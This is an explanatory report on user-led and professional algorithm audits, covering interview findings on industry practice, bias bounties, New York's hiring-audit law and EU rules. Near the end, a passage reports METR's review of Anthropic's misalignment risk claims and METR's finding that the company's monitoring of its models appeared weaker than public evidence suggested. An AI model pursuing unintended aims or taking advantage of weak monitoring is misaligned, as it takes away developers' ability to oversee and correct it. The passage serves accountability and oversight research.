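Whoever controls an audit can decide what it is about. One practitioner in the interview study observed that developers audit a product to find mistakes, whereas users might believe the product shouldn't exist at all. A bounty for biased outputs gives users no obvious way to raise that objection. They can raise it in a community-led audit, because the community helps set the questions and can take the results to court or to the press, though it still has no control over the company.

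Deng and colleagues suggest expanding WeAudit so that users can organise independently of practitioners. One of their models is Turkopticon, a site where online workers reviewed the people who hired them. Those workers were paid and still needed a way to act together, which is a good reason to doubt that paying users would be enough to give them power.

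## Whether companies and regulators act on user findings

A company decides for itself whether to fix a problem that a user reports, unless someone outside can force it to. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, a study by Eslami and colleagues, examines how companies make that decision. It draws on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had already tried involving users in audits.

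### Why companies involve users

The practitioners also used fairness toolkits (software that calculates bias statistics) or tests inside their own teams, and found both inadequate. The toolkits produced overall figures but couldn't show why a sentence offended someone. Internal testers shared the team's blind spots. One language team had no member who spoke the language it was working on. Another team invented profiles of Black artists to test a recommendation system, then realised that a group of white employees had written down their own preconceptions.

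Five practitioners also wanted users' reports to help them win arguments with colleagues. One said users' descriptions of bad experiences moved business owners more than numbers did. So a user's report can be useful inside a company even when the specialists learn nothing new from it. Eslami's argument from users' knowledge does not cover this benefit.

Teams found users through focus groups, paid online tasks and reporting features in their products. Six practitioners relied heavily on personal contacts or previous users. One American company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to judge its labels for a stretch of sea the two countries dispute. A team that recruits users through its own contacts will tend to miss people from groups that are underrepresented on its staff.

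Some companies have acted on what people told them. According to one practitioner, a small firm whose model predicted likely donors spoke to donors from minority backgrounds, realised that its data favoured rich white people, and changed how it built the model.

### What stops them

Six practitioners worried about publicity. One had watched users hunt for the worst possible output and post it on social media instead of reporting it. Another thought a user audit report would be "extremely useful if it only goes to us". A company has good reason to prefer private reports, but Twitter changed its cropping algorithm because users complained in public.

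Eight said that companies would prioritize some users' complaints over others'. One expected the business team to put a large group of researchers from a major institute ahead of a single user from a community college. Another described a vicious circle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving a study with a new group, but had none because the company had never counted the group as users.

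All 12 practitioners raised privacy or legal concerns. A team often needs to know an auditor's background to interpret a report, but collecting data on race or gender carries legal risks. Users might also upload other people's photographs as evidence. One practitioner feared that showing users too much about a language model would help competitors.

The interviewees all cared about fairness and worked in the United States, mostly at large companies. The study may therefore make the industry look more receptive than it is.

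### How a majority vote can hide a harm

All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to persuade their leadership. One product manager called a practitioner "distracting and counterproductive" for offering a complicated story when developers wanted a percentage.

The percentage of users who find an output harmful can be misleading. For example, suppose 100 users judge a caption containing an insult that few people outside one ethnic group would recognise.

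| | Users | Users who flag the caption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the insulted group | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| All users | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A majority vote clears the caption by 90 to 10. If a company instead picks five reviewers at random from a large population with these rates, the chance that at least three flag the caption is below 1%. That chance rises to about 94% if all five come from the insulted group.

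The company could instead investigate whenever anyone objects. With five random reviewers, that rule would catch this caption about 41% of the time, but it would also raise more false alarms. One practitioner said that ordinary crowd work discards the person who always disagrees, but in an audit "auditor number 39" may be the only one who has noticed the problem. But a team that wants to break results down by group needs personal data that its lawyers are nervous about.

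### Company programmes since 2021

Twitter had already removed its cropping algorithm when it held its 2021 bias bounty, a public competition to find biases in the algorithm's code. The bounty could therefore produce lessons but not a fix for that feature. Musk later disbanded the AI ethics team, the staff most likely to repeat the exercise.

Other companies have also asked users to help find problems in AI systems. Google's AI Test Kitchen let people experiment with its chatbots and report problems. OpenAI, following Twitter's example, held a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's bad answers. Meta used Dynabench, a platform where people try to make models fail, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, let users flag ethical or legal issues. Eslami and colleagues cite these as signs of growing interest but report no product changes that resulted from them. Contests are also temporary,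 so users need a permanent way to report problems that appear after later model updates.

Park and colleagues worked more closely with a company, developing HAAC with eBay staff. But the students used it on the researchers' own chatbot, so their findings were not about a live product. The project shows that a company will help develop user auditing, which is a smaller commitment than agreeing to fix the problems users find.

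The research institute Data & Society warns in *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* that organisations may ignore public input, misuse it or treat it as permission for bad outcomes. A company could, for instance, advertise that thousands of users tested a product without saying how many of their complaints it dismissed. The warning concerns public participation in general, but a practitioner in the interview study similarly worried that a company risks "ethics-washing" if it collects reports from marginalised users and fixes nothing.

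Eslami and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from security bug bounties. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, then publishes it if the company doesn't fix it within a set period. Applied to user findings, the rule would give companies some protection from unexpected bad publicity and give users some leverage. It would probably work less smoothly for bias, because engineers can usually agree on whether a security flaw is fixed, while a company and its users may disagree about whether a picture is still a stereotype.

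### Pressure without the company's consent

People can also act without waiting for an invitation. DeVrio and colleagues call this responding "from below", and they sort 169 responses from their 96 cases by how each one uses power:

- Protecting means limiting the harm directly. Bangladeshi Facebook users who felt that moderators misunderstood them mixed Bengali and English letters in their posts.
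- Pressuring means making those in charge change something. Three Californians proposed a ballot initiative on data privacy, more than 600,000 people signed it, and it later led to a law.
- Strengthening means building the ability to do either. San Diego residents who opposed "smart" streetlights studied the project's documents, formed a coalition and used what they had learned to lobby the council.

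When Uber and Lyft drivers turned off their apps together to fake a shortage and raise fares, they both protected their income and pressured the companies.

DeVrio and colleagues class everyday algorithm auditing mainly as "strengthening". An audit supplies evidence and credibility, but someone still has to use them in a news story, a lawsuit or a complaint. The Yelp business owners filed almost 700 complaints with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, but lost in court because they lacked scientific evidence.

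The taxonomy doesn't rate how well each response works, and because it draws on documented cases, it probably misses many failures that got little notice. Not everyone can use every tactic, either. For example, a driver who depends on an app for a living can't easily boycott it. DeVrio and colleagues say that people affected by a system shouldn't have to police it, and they want policymakers to make companies deal with harms before anyone has to protest.

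### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool will be used.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish one far below 0.8 and keep using the tool.

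For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and found 116 published up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though according to an industry report more than 98% use applicant-tracking software. Some of that software falls outside the law, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues named this situation "null compliance" in an earlier study.

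Most of the published ratios looked acceptable, but many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 women had not stated their sex and none of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. The required statistics also leave out age and disability, so a rejected applicant who suspected either kind of bias could not use them to check.

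Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), added that applicants often don't know that AI has screened them. A complaints system can do little for these applicants because they don't know they have a reason to complain.

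The law still led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools before anyone enforced it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That may have spared some applicants a biased tool, but it doesn't show that any employer fixed one.

### European rules

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditors recommend changes, the company must make them or explain in writing why it won't, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the act. Article 40 gives approved researchers a way to request internal data.

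Even so, an auditor paid by the platform has a reason to keep the client happy. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) classify Article 37 auditors as "internal" because these auditors have a contract with the company, and treat Article 40 researchers as external. They recommend public reporting and standards of conduct to guard against conflicts of interest. An ordinary user would not normally qualify for the access that Article 40 gives researchers.

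Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to a national regulator about a suspected breach. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets anyone report a suspected breach to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products are lawful. A well-documented user audit could strengthen such a complaint. But the complaint has to allege that a company broke the law, and many outputs that users find insulting are legal. Neither act entitles complainants to have the system changed.

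### When audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues examined 341 academic papers on auditing, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies, companies and government bodies. Only some of the audits led to accountability. This depended more on whether an audit named a specific target, made specific demands and reached people who could act on it than on its timing or the type of auditor.

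Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped end a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients and helped bring about a settlement that restricted Facebook's housing advertisements. Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent outlets to study, so the average newspaper investigation surely achieves less. But such investigations fit Eslami's case well, because they often begin with tips from the public, which reporters then test with data and statistics.

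Auditors' access to a company achieved less on its own. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. The company announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable.

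| | Access to the system | Timing | Independence | Power to compel a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User audit | Usually only the outputs users can see | Mostly after release, unless a company invites earlier testing | High when users lead, lower when the company sets the task | None directly; users need publicity, regulators or courts |
| Expert audit by staff or paid consultants | Can include code, data and internal records | Before or after release | Limited, because the company pays and may set the scope | None; auditors must persuade managers |
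| Expert audit by outsiders | Mostly outputs and public records | Usually after release | High, though companies may retaliate | None directly; outsiders need publicity, regulators or courts |
| Regulatory audit | Whatever the law allows | Set by law or by the regulator | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Ranges from publication only, as in New York, to fines |

A recent expert review shows how much access can matter. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But METR also reported that examples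 withheld from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR did not compare its work with user audits, but the two are suited to finding different problems. Users could not have inspected those examples by chatting with the model, however many of them tried, and METR's review was not designed to discover that a chatbot gives a carer insulting advice about her mother. Like users, METR could criticise the company but could not order it to change anything.

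Eslami presents user audits as a complement to other kinds of audit. She, DeVrio and Holstein describe support for action from below as an addition to "efforts to mitigate harms from above", such as helping developers assess their own systems. She also helped write *Auditing AI*, which is largely about professional audits. Her co-author Matias says in *Book* (2026) that *Auditing AI* is for leaders, lawyers, officials, journalists and anyone else who wonders whether software is working as it should. Another co-author, Danaé Metaxa, told Penn Engineering in *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026) that most AI audits happen without the company's cooperation, and that she and her co-authors hope regulators will one day require it.

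An old case in the book shows how the routes can work together. American Airlines built SABRE, a booking system for travel agents, and rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results. They collected evidence of this from outside the company. When the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983, American's president, Robert Crandall, testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system, according to Cathy Davidson's review of *Auditing AI* (2026). American had built the bias deliberately and did not want to fix it, but the board had the power to ban it and did so.
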